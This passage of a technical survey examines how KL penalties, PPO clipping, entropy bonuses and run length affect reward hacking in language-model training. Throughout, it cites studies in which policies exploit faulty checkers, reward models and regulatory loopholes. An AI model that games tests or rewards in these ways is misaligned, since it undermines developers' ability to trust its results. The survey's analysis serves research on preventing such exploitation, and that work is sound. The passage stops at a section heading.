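A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from its starting point in any direction, including directions in which the reward is reliable. SignCert-PO, a method for training against a reward model, instead weights each response by how reliably the reward model indicates whether it should become more or less likely. The method estimates the smallest change to the reward model's parameters that would turn an above-average response into a below-average one. If a tiny change is enough, the response gets less weight in the update. Responses that would need a larger change keep their full weight, however far they move the policy from its starting point.

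PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning) changes the reward model before policy training starts. It lowers the scores of responses that an optimizer would favor, as far as the preference data allow. A policy trained on the adjusted reward earns less for responses whose quality the data leave uncertain, and it can move far from the reference policy without a KL penalty. Unlike SignCert-PO, PET builds caution into the reward scores, so it affects every later policy update.

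Both approaches require a learned reward model with some detectable uncertainty. They can't be applied to a unit test that accepts a hard-coded answer, because the test has no parameters to perturb and no preference data to be pessimistic about. They also offer little protection against confident errors that the reward model's training data support, such as a preference for long answers that human raters shared.

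Another remedy is to collect new preference data from the current policy and retrain the reward model between rounds. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to estimate the effect. If the coefficients stay the same in every round and distances, measured as the square root of KL, add up, then k rounds multiply the peak gold reward by k and the KL at the peak by k². Four rounds would allow 16 times as much KL before gold reward declined. They did not test this rule, and they expected it to fail when rounds become very short. Reference resets, by contrast, move the reference policy without giving the reward model any new information.

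For automatic checkers, the equivalent step is fixing the checker, and which errors are fixed can matter more than how many. Li and colleagues trained from a starting model that could already produce two kinds of wrong answer that the checker accepted, one that worked on all 64 problems and one specific to each problem. They compared two repairs that each removed 64 accepted errors. After training, the model was 98.7 percent accurate when the shared error had been removed and 90.9 percent accurate when the problem-specific errors had been removed. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The checker's reward was at least 0.97 out of 1 in all these runs, so a developer watching only the reward would have seen no difference between the two repairs.

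## Clipping in PPO: how much it limits each update and the whole run

The PPO clip measures change only from the rollout policy, which the training code replaces with every batch, so it does not keep the model close to where training began. A reader may think it does because, when a recipe has no KL penalty, the clip is usually the only part of the objective that refers to an earlier version of the policy.

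### The clipped objective

For each token in a sampled response, let r be its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the rollout policy. Let A be the advantage, which measures how much better the response scored than expected. In GRPO, every token in a response has the same advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest edge of the range. At ε = 0.2 the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and the objective pushes on the token's probability as follows.

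| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Up | Up | No push |
| Negative advantage | No push | Down | Down |

When a token's advantage A is positive, raising its probability raises the objective until the ratio reaches 1.2. Above 1.2, the clipped term is smaller than the unclipped one and stays at 1.2 · A, so the token's gradient is zero. When A is negative, the gradient is zero once the ratio falls below the lower clipping limit.

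In the other two cases outside the clipping range, the token's probability has moved the wrong way. A token from a good response may have become less likely because of updates on other tokens, and the objective keeps pushing its probability back up however far it has fallen. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the clip acts only where further movement would improve the objective. The minimum in the formula causes this. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried clipping without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and got extremely poor results.

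### Why ratios leave the range

The objective stops improving once a token's ratio passes the edge of the clipping range, so it neither pushes the ratio further out nor pulls it back. A single large update can still carry a ratio from 1 to well outside the range. The optimizer's momentum and updates for other tokens, which share the same weights, can then push it further.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, point out that every ratio equals 1 at the start of a batch, so the first update is the same as it would be without clipping. Its size depends on the learning rate and the steepness of the objective. When they trained a simulated humanoid robot, the largest ratios consistently exceeded the clipping limit. Wang and colleagues saw ratios above 4 on almost all their control tasks, although the upper limit was 1.2. They also proved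 that when a ratio is already outside the range, a small enough step moves it further out if the batch's overall gradient points the same way as that token's gradient would without clipping. This condition held for 25 to 45 percent of samples, depending on the task.

These results matter because PPO's designers meant the clip to do the job of a trust region with less computation. A trust region is a neighbourhood around the rollout policy where the batch gives a reliable estimate of whether a change will raise the reward. PPO's predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), enforces one by capping the KL divergence between successive policies. The clip applies only to tokens that the rollout policy sampled, and Wang and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between the rollout policy and the updated policy can therefore be infinite even when the sampled token's ratio stays in range.

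Suppose the rollout policy gives token A a probability of 50 percent, B 49.99 percent and C 0.01 percent, and it samples A. If a new policy gives A and C 50 percent each, A's ratio is exactly 1, so the clip has no effect, even though C is now 5,000 times as likely. KL(new ‖ rollout) is 4.3 nats. KL(rollout ‖ new), which the proof uses, is infinite because the new policy gives B zero probability.

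*A Unified Framework for Rethinking Policy Divergence Measures in GRPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also classifies the clips in PPO, GRPO and DAPO as imposing no trust-region constraint. According to *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022), a trust region measured by total variation would hold if all the ratios stayed between 0.5 and 2, but the clip doesn't ensure that they do.

Engstrom and colleagues found that the average KL between successive policies stayed low in well-tuned PPO runs, even when individual probability ratios exceeded the clipping limit. They attribute much of this to the optimizer's settings. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) likewise argues that PPO needs help from adaptive learning rates or early stopping, because a zero gradient can't correct a policy that has left the trust region. An auditor estimating how far one batch can move a policy should therefore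 check the learning rate and the number of updates as well as ε.

Even a perfectly enforced trust region would not prevent the true reward from falling. The theory behind trust regions guarantees that a small enough update will not lower the proxy reward used in training, and this guarantee still holds when the policy is learning to exploit the proxy.

### Compounding across batches

Even if the clip held every ratio inside its range, a token's probability could rise by a factor of up to 1 + ε per batch. These increases could compound, because each batch's ratio is relative to the probability at the start of that batch. At ε = 0.2, a token that starts at 1 percent could reach 1.2 percent after one batch, 6.2 percent after ten and near certainty after 26. The table gives the minimum number of batches for other cases.

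| Starting probability | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.28 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49 | 26 | 19 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97 | 51 | 38 | 4 |
| 1 in a million | 145 | 76 | 56 | 6 |
| 1 in a billion | 218 | 114 | 84 | 9 |

Halving ε roughly doubles the number of batches the token needs to take over, but no positive ε prevents this, so the clip can delay an exploit without limiting how far it eventually goes. At ε = 0.2, 140 batches would be enough for a token that starts with a probability of one in a million to take over. That is the length of the shortest run among the recipes listed earlier, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run contained 650 batches.

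An exploit becomes dominant sooner when it depends on several uncertain tokens, because PPO and GRPO clip each token separately. If ten tokens each become 20 percent more likely, the whole sequence becomes 6.2 times as likely. At that rate, a one-in-a-million sequence could become dominant in eight batches.

For a single rare token, the wait can be much longer than the table suggests, because the policy has to sample the token before training can reinforce it directly. With batches of 8,192 responses, each with a one-in-a-million chance of using the exploit, the first example appears after about 120 batches on average. If the clip then allows only a 20 percent rise, the next example takes about another 100 batches. If each batch that contains the exploit raises its probability by exactly 20 percent, the whole climb takes nearly 800 batches, longer than R1-Zero's run. The clip matters here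 because it keeps one lucky sample from changing the policy drastically. But this protection is fragile, because ratios can overshoot the range, and updates on similar responses can make the exploit more likely before the policy ever samples it.

The policy can also move far over a whole run even if each batch changes it only slightly. If KL grows with the square of the number of steps, as it roughly did in the 2022 gold-reward experiments, 100 updates that each move the policy by 0.001 nats could together move it by 10 nats.

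The clip also slows the removal of an exploit. Suppose half the responses use a trick that one token triggers, and a developer then fixes the checker that rewarded it. If each batch can lower that token's probability by at most 20 percent of its current value, reducing it from one half to one in a thousand takes at least 28 batches.

### When the clip has no effect

Every ratio starts at 1, so ε has no effect when training makes only one update per batch of fresh samples, as in the Open-Reasoner-Zero recipe. With 16 updates per batch, as in R1-Zero, clipping can affect at most 15 of them.

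Most pipelines generate responses with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another. Numerical differences between the two can give the same token slightly different probabilities even when the weights are identical. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that the ratio between these probabilities varied widely for rare tokens in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. If the code takes the rollout probabilities from the inference engine, the clip may act on this numerical noise even at the first update. Recomputing them with the training program avoids this at the first update, because the ratio is then exactly 1.

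The clip fraction, the share of tokens on which the clip acts, is small in measured runs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that it is usually below 1 percent in GRPO training. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with ε = 0.2 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, it averaged about 0.1 percent and never exceeded 0.2 percent.

If 0.1 percent of tokens are clipped, that is about four tokens in a 4,096-token response, and those four may matter more than the rest. Qi and colleagues found that clipped tokens mostly had a rollout probability below 15 percent and often came at points where the model was uncertain. When they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model without clipping tokens whose rollout probability was below 10 percent, it learned substantially faster. So clipping did slow change at those points, although the experiment measured legitimate gains in mathematics.

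### Replacing the ratio with a divergence

PPO's clip allows smaller changes in probability for rare tokens than for common ones, because it limits the ratio of new to old probability. Qi and colleagues give two examples at ε = 0.2. When a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81, so the clip does not act, even though 19 percent of the total probability has moved to other tokens. A rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 moves less than 1 percent of the total, but its ratio of 100 is far above the limit of 1.2.

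Total variation at a given position equals half the average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from the rollout policy. The clip tests |r − 1| for a single sampled token, which is a very noisy estimate of that average.

Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) replaces PPO's clip with a limit on divergence from the rollout policy. Like the clip, the limit is one-sided. It blocks a token's update when the divergence at that position already exceeds a threshold δ and the update would move the policy further away. Calculating the divergence over the whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so the simplest version treats each position as a choice between the sampled token and everything else, and checks whether the sampled token's probability has changed by more than δ. A version that tracked the 20 most likely tokens performed about equally well.

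Qi and colleagues first tested stability on 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a sound method should learn to solve nearly all of them, and DPPO did. Methods with no trust region eventually collapsed, even at the low learning rates typical of language model training. A version of DPPO that measured change relative to recomputed probabilities, instead of the inference engine's original ones, also collapsed.

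To find the updates responsible, they started from an unstable method and blocked only updates that lowered a token's probability by at least 0.5 in a response with negative advantage. This stabilized training, although such updates made up no more than 0.5 percent of the total. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, training collapsed again. The instability in these runs therefore came from large cuts to the probability of likely tokens, which the ordinary clip limits only loosely.

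In larger tests on competition mathematics, DPPO learned faster and more steadily than GRPO with a widened upper clip. It also raised the score from a learned reward model faster in two chatbot-style runs. One of the resulting models won 80.9 percent of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark, after correction for response length. None of these experiments measured exploitation, and proxy reward can rise faster either because the policy is improving or because it is learning an exploit.

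DPPO should delay rare exploits less than PPO's clip does. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the simplest version of DPPO is equivalent to a clip with range 1 ± δ/p, where p is the token's rollout probability. With δ = 0.2, the value the paper uses as an illustration, a one-in-a-million token could reach 20 percent in one batch and near certainty in five. Reaching 20 percent would take 67 batches under an ordinary clip with ε = 0.2. These are nominal limits, and a low learning rate would usually keep the changes smaller. The fall from 0.99 to 0.80 would still be allowed, since 0.19 is below the threshold.

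Like the clip, DPPO stops pushing a token further once it reaches the boundary, but does not pull it back. Yao and colleagues therefore replace DPPO's hard cutoff with a gradient that shrinks as a token approaches the boundary and reverses beyond it. This should keep each update closer to the intended region. Their method still measures change from the latest rollout policy, so each new batch allows further change.

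### Asymmetric clip ranges

A less drastic way to help rare tokens is to widen only the upper side of the range, as the DAPO recipe does with 0.2 downward and 0.28 upward. *BandPO* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) explains why any fixed upper limit fits some tokens badly. At ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.08 can gain only 0.016 per batch. Letting it gain 0.4 would require ε = 5, but that limit would have no effect on a token at 0.8, since a probability can't exceed 1. Even at ε = 0.2, the upper limit never affects a token whose probability is above 1/1.2, or about 83 percent, so the clip doesn't slow the growth of an exploit that is already that common.

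Developers raised the upper clipping limit mainly to slow the decline in entropy (the randomness of the policy's choices). *What Broke & Why* found that this delayed the decline but did not prevent it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried 15 combinations of upper and lower limits on a 3-billion-parameter model and found that the two limits together control entropy.

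Relaxing the lower limit has given less consistent results. In *BAPO* (2025), widening the upper range improved performance, but widening the lower range reduced it. Qi and colleagues relaxed the limits only for rare tokens. Removing the upper limit did little to speed up learning, while removing the lower one made early learning much faster before performance dropped, and removing both worked best. The experiments used different models and relaxed the clip for different sets of tokens, so they don't establish one best way to set the two limits.

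None of them counted exploits, but raising the upper limit probably lets exploits spread faster. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.28 cuts the minimum time for a one-in-a-million token to take over from 76 batches to 56, and the calculation is the same whether the token begins an insight or an exploit.

### Random rewards and existing habits

The clip might influence what a policy learns as well as how fast. The evidence comes from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each response a reward of 0 or 1 by coin flip. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. The share of answers in which the model wrote out its reasoning as Python code rose from 65 percent to over 90 percent. The model couldn't run the code, but its answers in this style were more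 accurate even before training.

Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right. Advantages average zero, so without clipping, the updates that raise and lower a token's probability should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues calculated that clipping upsets this balance. A token with a probability of 50 percent can gain 10 percentage points before clipping removes the gradient, while a token at 1 percent can gain only 0.2. They proposed that this reinforces whatever the model already tends to do, which for this model included a useful habit.

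To test the idea, Shao and colleagues removed the clip in three ways: switching it off in the code, enlarging the update batch to match the rollout batch, and shrinking the rollout batch instead. None gave a robust improvement over 650 steps, but results without the clip varied greatly between random seeds, and some runs improved by chance. In their February 2026 revision, they still attribute the effect to the clip. They also report that random and other uninformative rewards often brought no gain in Llama3 and OLMo2 models.

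Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment and found nearly the opposite. Their runs without the clip often improved, and runs with it could get worse. They calculated that, at their settings, the typical size of the unclipped learning signal was at least 17 times that of the clip's correction. They concluded that the clip's bias was too small to teach the model anything.

That calculation is weaker evidence against the clipping explanation than it seems, because under random rewards the larger signal changes sign from one response to the next and averages out, while a small bias in a constant direction can accumulate over hundreds of updates. The repeated runs are better evidence, but results vary between seeds, which limits what a few runs can show.

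Chen and colleagues instead attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model on the training problems. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers rose from 65.6 to 76.6 percent accuracy within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clip. Around step 150, its gradients exploded and accuracy fell sharply. Developers keep the clip to avoid this kind of instability, whatever its effect on the model's existing habits.

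A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of their text, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8 percent. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The review leaves the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clip settings.

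If the clip reinforces common behaviour, it could also strengthen an exploit that the model already uses often, even when the reward doesn't favour it. No one in this dispute tested that. Careful groups disagree about whether the effect helps, harms or exists, so developers can't count on it to restrain exploitation.

### PPO's implicit limit and overoptimization

One observation, made by Gao and colleagues in 2022, suggests that the clip might protect the true reward. They noted that PPO's objective implicitly penalizes moving away from a recent policy, which also makes KL from the initial policy grow much more slowly. They wrote that this indirect effect seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, but that they did not know why.

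The experiment can't isolate the effect of the clip. It varied the explicit penalty but kept the same PPO settings, so it compared the clip alone with the clip plus a penalty. The wider gap between proxy and gold reward in the penalized runs therefore doesn't show that removing or loosening the clip would also have widened the gap.

The difference may arise because the explicit penalty favours exploits that add little KL, whereas the clip does not penalise distance from the initial policy. The clip mostly slows sudden changes in the probabilities of rare tokens, which might give ordinary improvements time to spread before a rare exploit does. Gold reward still fell in the runs that had only the clip, so any protection was temporary. Repeating the runs with several values of ε and comparing gold reward at equal proxy reward would show whether the clip contributed to that protection.

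## Entropy bonuses: what they keep random and what they leave open

Unlike the KL penalty and the PPO clip, which compare the policy with an earlier copy of itself, an entropy bonus rewards only randomness in the policy's choices. A policy that varies its cheats can therefore earn as much of the bonus as one that varies its honest answers.

### Entropy in numbers

The entropy of a next-token distribution p, in nats, is

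H = −Σ p(v) · log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

| Next-token distribution | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| One certain token | 0 |
| Two tokens, 99% and 1% | 0.056 |
| Two tokens, 90% and 10% | 0.33 |
| Two tokens, 50% each | 0.69 |
| 100,000 tokens, all equally likely | 11.5 |

The bonus adds α times the entropy to the training objective to encourage exploration. Training can only reinforce responses that the policy samples, so a policy that settles on one approach too early may never find a better one. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, calls the bonus a common way to prevent this.

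Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across responses, regardless of which responses are likely. A policy that solves a task 99 percent of the time and cheats 1 percent of the time has the same entropy, over those two options, as one that cheats 99 percent of the time. If an exploit grows from 1 percent to 99 percent of responses, entropy rises until the exploit reaches half of them and then falls back to its starting value.

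The bonus is also a KL penalty in disguise. With N possible responses,

KL(policy ‖ uniform) = log N − H

Since log N is constant, rewarding entropy is the same as penalizing distance from a policy that picks every response with equal probability. That uniform policy assigns the same probability to an exploit, an honest solution and a string of gibberish, whereas a language model used as the reference makes at least some exploits improbable.

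### The optimum with both terms

Suppose a pipeline has a KL penalty with weight β and an entropy bonus with weight α. For one prompt, the objective is

average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference) + α · H

The derivation for the KL penalty alone, with the same multiplier λ, now gives

R(y) + β · log reference(y) − (α + β) · (log policy(y) + 1) + λ = 0

and therefore

optimal(y) ∝ reference(y)^(β/(α+β)) · exp(R(y)/(α+β))

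The KL-only optimum keeps the reference policy's odds between equally rewarded responses. The entropy bonus raises those odds to the power β/(α+β), which brings them closer to even. The table shows this for an exploit that starts 1,000 times rarer than an equally rewarded honest response.

| α relative to β | How much rarer the exploit is at the optimum |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 1,000 times |
| One tenth | 534 times |
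| Equal | 32 times |
| Five times | 3.2 times |
| Nine times | 2 times |

A small α can still be large relative to β. DeepSeek-R1-Zero used β = 0.001, so adding a bonus with α = 0.005 would make α five times β, which matches the "five times" row.

The bonus has the opposite effect on an exploit that the KL penalty has already failed to contain. With only a KL penalty at β = 0.04, an exploit that starts out 10,000 times rarer than a failing answer but earns 1 more unit of reward ends up about 7 million times more common than that answer. Adding an entropy bonus with α = 0.04 reduces this to about 2,700 times. The joint optimum is the KL-only optimum sampled at a higher temperature, so suppressed responses become more common and dominant ones slightly less common, but the bonus never changes which of two individual responses is more likely.

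The total probability of a kind of response can change more, because entropy counts every wording separately. Suppose the reference policy writes a particular honest solution 10 percent of the time and cheats 0.01 percent of the time, spread evenly over 1,000 variants, and that the honest solution and all the cheats earn the same reward. With α = β, the optimal policy cheats as often as it gives the honest solution. The honest solution would gain instead if it had more variants, but many cheats, such as exiting before the tests run, leave more room for variation.

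*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* derives that, without a KL penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(R/α) and no longer depends on the reference policy. Gibberish can then make up most of the output because there are so many possible gibberish responses. A 100,000-token vocabulary allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. If 10¹⁸ of them earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the good ones make up most of the optimal policy's output only when α is below about 0.0009. Longer responses also have more total entropy, so the same paper divides the entropy term by response length to keep the policy from earning the bonus by rambling.

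### A robustness theorem and its limits

The best argument that entropy protects the true reward comes from Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. In their robotics example, a simulated arm trained with ordinary reinforcement learning always pushed a puck to its goal along the same route, and failed when the researchers blocked that route with an obstacle. An arm trained with an entropy bonus had learned many routes, some of which still worked. Similarly, a policy that spreads its probability over many high-reward responses loses little if the reward for one of them was wrong.

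Their theorem assumes that the proxy reward is finite and that the policy gives every action some probability. An adversary then chooses the true reward from a set that limits how far the proxy can overrate responses. For a single choice with bonus weight α, the set contains every true reward satisfying

α · log Σ exp([proxy(y) − true(y)]/α) ≤ ε

Working through their proof for this case, the worst true reward in the set comes to

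average proxy reward + α · H − ε

Maximizing proxy reward plus the entropy bonus therefore also maximizes the worst case. How useful this guarantee is depends on how large ε must be to include the flaw a developer worries about.

Suppose the proxy never exceeds 1, and k different responses earn 1 when they deserve 0. Covering that flaw requires ε to be at least 1 + α · log k, so the guaranteed true reward is at most

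α · (H − log k)

This is positive only if H exceeds log k, or roughly, if the policy spreads its probability over more responses than the flaw affects. A policy with 0.25 nats of entropy per token has 50 nats over a 200-token response. If a checker accepts a cheat followed by any ten-token comment, the flaw affects at least 10⁵⁰ responses, so log k is at least 115. Since 50 is less than 115, the theorem guarantees nothing useful in this case. It is better suited to isolated errors, but a systematic flaw in a reward model or test suite usually affects a huge number of responses.

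Eysenbach and Levine tested changes to the reward on four simulated control tasks and found that training with an entropy bonus did better on the worst-case reward. This worst-case reward was the original reward minus the log-probability of the action, which on average equals reward plus entropy, so the test measured nearly the same quantity that the method maximizes. Their other experiments changed physical conditions and found robustness only with relatively large bonuses. For reward errors, they report a surprising result in an appendix that raising the entropy weight α shrinks the set of true rewards covered for a given proxy.

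### Entropy collapse

Most work on entropy in language models is about how it disappears. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and programming, without an entropy bonus or KL penalty. Entropy fell sharply at the start and kept falling towards zero. On average, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates.

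One formula fitted the relation between validation accuracy R and entropy H:

R = −a · exp(H) + b

The coefficients a and b depend on the model and the training data, but three different training algorithms gave the same curve. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of b − a. A curve fitted to the first 36 training steps of Qwen2.5 models predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

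R in the formula is accuracy on held-out problems, so the formula is not a law about reward in general. Cui and colleagues chose checkable tasks to avoid reward hacking, assuming that a verifiable reward leaves no gap between proxy and truth. The curve therefore cannot show whether falling entropy accompanies real improvement or reward hacking on tasks where such a gap exists. Cui and colleagues also say that the relation may not be universal, since other models and training data have shown different patterns.

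Their analysis of the cause is more useful for studying exploits. For a simple policy with a separate parameter for each choice, one update changes entropy by approximately

−(learning rate) · Cov(log p, p · A)

where p is the probability of a choice, A its advantage, and Cov their covariance under the current policy. Reinforcing a likely choice lowers entropy, and reinforcing a rare one raises it. Entropy usually falls because a trained language model's favourite choices tend to be the right ones, especially on easy problems. A rare exploit that starts earning high reward would push entropy up at first.

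Entropy can also change for reasons unrelated to what the reward favours. A formula from Chen and colleagues implies that, in training on random rewards without clipping, entropy falls on average if the model starts with a 50–50 choice between two options and rises if it starts at 99–1. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) reports on small Llama and Qwen models trained as agents on household, shopping and search tasks. Their entropy stayed fairly low early on, then rose sharply once reward had levelled off. In one case, reward crashed afterwards.

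### Collapse as an accidental brake

Collapse could prevent some exploitation by accident, because a policy that stops sampling rare responses can't find an exploit among them. Sampling temperature has a similar effect that is easier to calculate. Sampling at temperature τ raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results, so temperatures below 1 make rare tokens rarer.

Suppose an exploit requires three unlikely choices in a row, each with a probability of 1 percent against a single 99 percent alternative. Cui and colleagues sampled 4,096 responses per batch in their main runs. At that batch size, the first example would take about 244 batches to appear, on average.

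| Temperature | Chance of each unlikely choice | Chance of the exploit | Batches until the first example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.047% | 1 in 9.5 billion | 2.3 million |
| 1.0 | 1% | 1 in a million | 244 |
| 1.2 | 2.1% | 1 in 104,000 | 25 |

A modest change in temperature can determine whether a run encounters this exploit. Raising the temperature mid-run, as GLM-4.5's developers did, helps a policy find both new solutions and new exploits.

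Entropy collapse holds back only exploits that are still rare when entropy falls. If the policy already exploits the checker often, collapse can entrench that behavior and make legitimate solutions too rare for training to recover them after someone fixes the checker. Since most of the fall comes early, the outcome may depend on what the policy happens to find in the first few hundred updates.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) offers evidence that low entropy can even speed up exploitation. It took three models trained on stored preference data under KL constraints of different strengths, then trained each against a learned proxy reward while measuring true accuracy on grade-school maths. The most tightly constrained model had the lowest entropy, and training corrupted it fastest. The paper suggests that this model's narrow range of responses lay further from the reward model's training data,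 where the reward was less reliable. The three models differed in more than entropy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The paper also argues that a tighter constraint should lower entropy because entropy rises with temperature, but that fact implies the opposite.

### What entropy-preserving methods release

Developers trying to prevent entropy collapse have mostly found the plain bonus hard to use. In tests by Cui and colleagues, coefficients (α) of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. At 0.005 entropy was stable, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. Mistral found that the right coefficient also depends on the data. With the same coefficient, a 3-billion-parameter model's entropy fell on maths problems but grew excessively on a mixture of maths and code. Mistral raised PPO's upper clipping limit instead.

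Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that act on the tiny share of tokens that contribute most to the covariance in their formula. Clip-Cov picks 0.02 percent of tokens at random from this group and drops them from the update. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty towards the rollout policy to the top 0.02 or 0.2 percent. The table gives average accuracy over seven maths benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
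|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Higher upper clipping limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO did once GRPO's entropy had levelled off. KL-Cov and the related Clip-Cov both limit updates on tokens that are already likely and that training is making likelier. A rare token with a high advantage falls outside that group, so neither method slows an exploit's early growth. They might slow the last stage of its growth, when its tokens have become common. They also keep the policy exploring for longer, which gives it more chances to find an exploit.

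BandPO (Li and colleagues) adapts the clipping range to each token's probability, which lets the probabilities of rare tokens rise much further. At the paper's illustrative KL limit of 0.1, a token with a one-in-a-million probability could rise to almost 10 percent in a single batch if the learning rate allowed it.

Higher entropy doesn't guarantee useful exploration. *What Broke & Why* describes runs without Clip-Cov in which entropy stayed up while accuracy fluctuated, and a run with Clip-Cov whose response length later collapsed. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found high entropy at words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", and alongside rare solutions. A model might find a new proof technique at these points, or it might special-case the tests.

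### Exploitation with and without a bonus

Three experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear directly on whether an entropy term restrains exploitation, and none found dependable protection.

The most detailed test of entropy bonuses is in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, which trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts against a learned reward model and had GPT-4o-mini compare the results with reference summaries. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three model sizes overoptimized quickly regardless of the entropy coefficient. At 10⁻⁷, the 1-billion-parameter model trained stably and improved, but it did about as well with the coefficient set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized even at 5 × 10⁻⁸ and never improved on its starting point. With a KL penalty instead of an entropy bonus, the same model trained stably at 10⁻⁶, 20 times that rate.

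Entropy fell in the stable runs and rose in the overoptimized ones. This fits the covariance formula, since reinforcing unusual text raises entropy. But it doesn't prove that the bonus caused the damage, and each setting had only one run. The lower learning rate explains the stable results better than the bonus.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, looked for exploits in simulated regulations. They built 72 environments, 32 of them based on real rules whose loopholes authorities had later closed, and rewarded a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for strategies that scored well under the rules. The prompt didn't ask for loopholes. After each round, the researchers banned the loopholes that the model had found. In the 32 environments based on real rules, the model rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that authorities had closed.

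Adding an entropy term or a KL penalty changed the results only slightly. Lowering the sampling temperature reduced exploration most consistently, as the calculation above suggests, but the model still found many loopholes. The researchers kept banning known loopholes, so the model had to keep searching for new ones. Exploration therefore probably mattered more here than in an ordinary run, where a policy can repeat the first exploit that works.

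*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) varied the entropy bonus coefficient in small grid worlds designed to test AI safety problems. Low coefficients gave results indistinguishable from the main runs. High ones made the model's text break down, so a strong enough bonus can prevent a policy from exploiting a reward only by preventing it from doing anything useful.

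## Training length, sample budgets and early stopping

The length of a training run can limit proxy exploitation even in a pipeline with no KL penalty, clipping or entropy bonus. In a short run, the policy has less time to move away from the reference policy. It also samples fewer responses, so it may never produce a rare exploit for training to reinforce. A developer who watches the run may also stop it before an exploit becomes common.

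### How far the policy moves

Gao and colleagues found that KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps in runs without a KL penalty, so doubling the steps roughly quadruples the KL. A run that reaches 10 nats after 400 steps had about 2.5 nats after 200 and will have about 40 after 800.

Near the starting point, KL is proportional to the square of the change in the weights. Quadratic growth in KL therefore suggests that the weights move in proportion to the number of steps, as they do when successive updates point in similar directions. If the updates pointed in random directions, they would partly cancel, and KL would grow only linearly with the number of steps.

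By the same reasoning, halving the learning rate has about the same effect on KL as halving the length of the run, as long as the policy stays near its starting point. The learning rate can also change the outcome for an exploit, as it did in Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment.

Many recipes lower the learning rate during the run. Under a cosine schedule, the rate falls smoothly from its peak to near zero and averages about half the peak. At step 200, a 200-step run has a rate near zero while a 400-step run still has about half its peak rate, so the shorter run is not equivalent to the first half of the longer one. If the exploit rate levels off near the end of a run, it may do so only because the learning rate is almost zero.

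Quadratic growth also makes it possible to restate the 2022 law for reinforcement learning in steps. The distance d in that law is the square root of KL, so it grows in proportion to the step count. Suppose a run ends at x times the step where gold reward peaks. Substituting d = x · e^(α/β − 1) into d(α − β log d) gives

gold reward = peak gold reward · x(1 − log x)

The second factor does not contain the coefficients α and β, so the share of the peak gain that a run keeps depends only on x.

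| Length of run relative to the peak | Share of the peak gain kept |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 97% |
| 1 | 100% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 2.7 | 0% |
| 3 | −30% |

Under this law, a developer can miss the peak by a quarter of the run and lose only about 3 percent of the gain. Stopping at half the right length loses much less of the gain than running to twice that length. But the law describes average scores from a learned reward model, in runs without a KL penalty. An exploit that fools a pass/fail checker can spread through the model's outputs much more abruptly.

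### Which exploits a run finds

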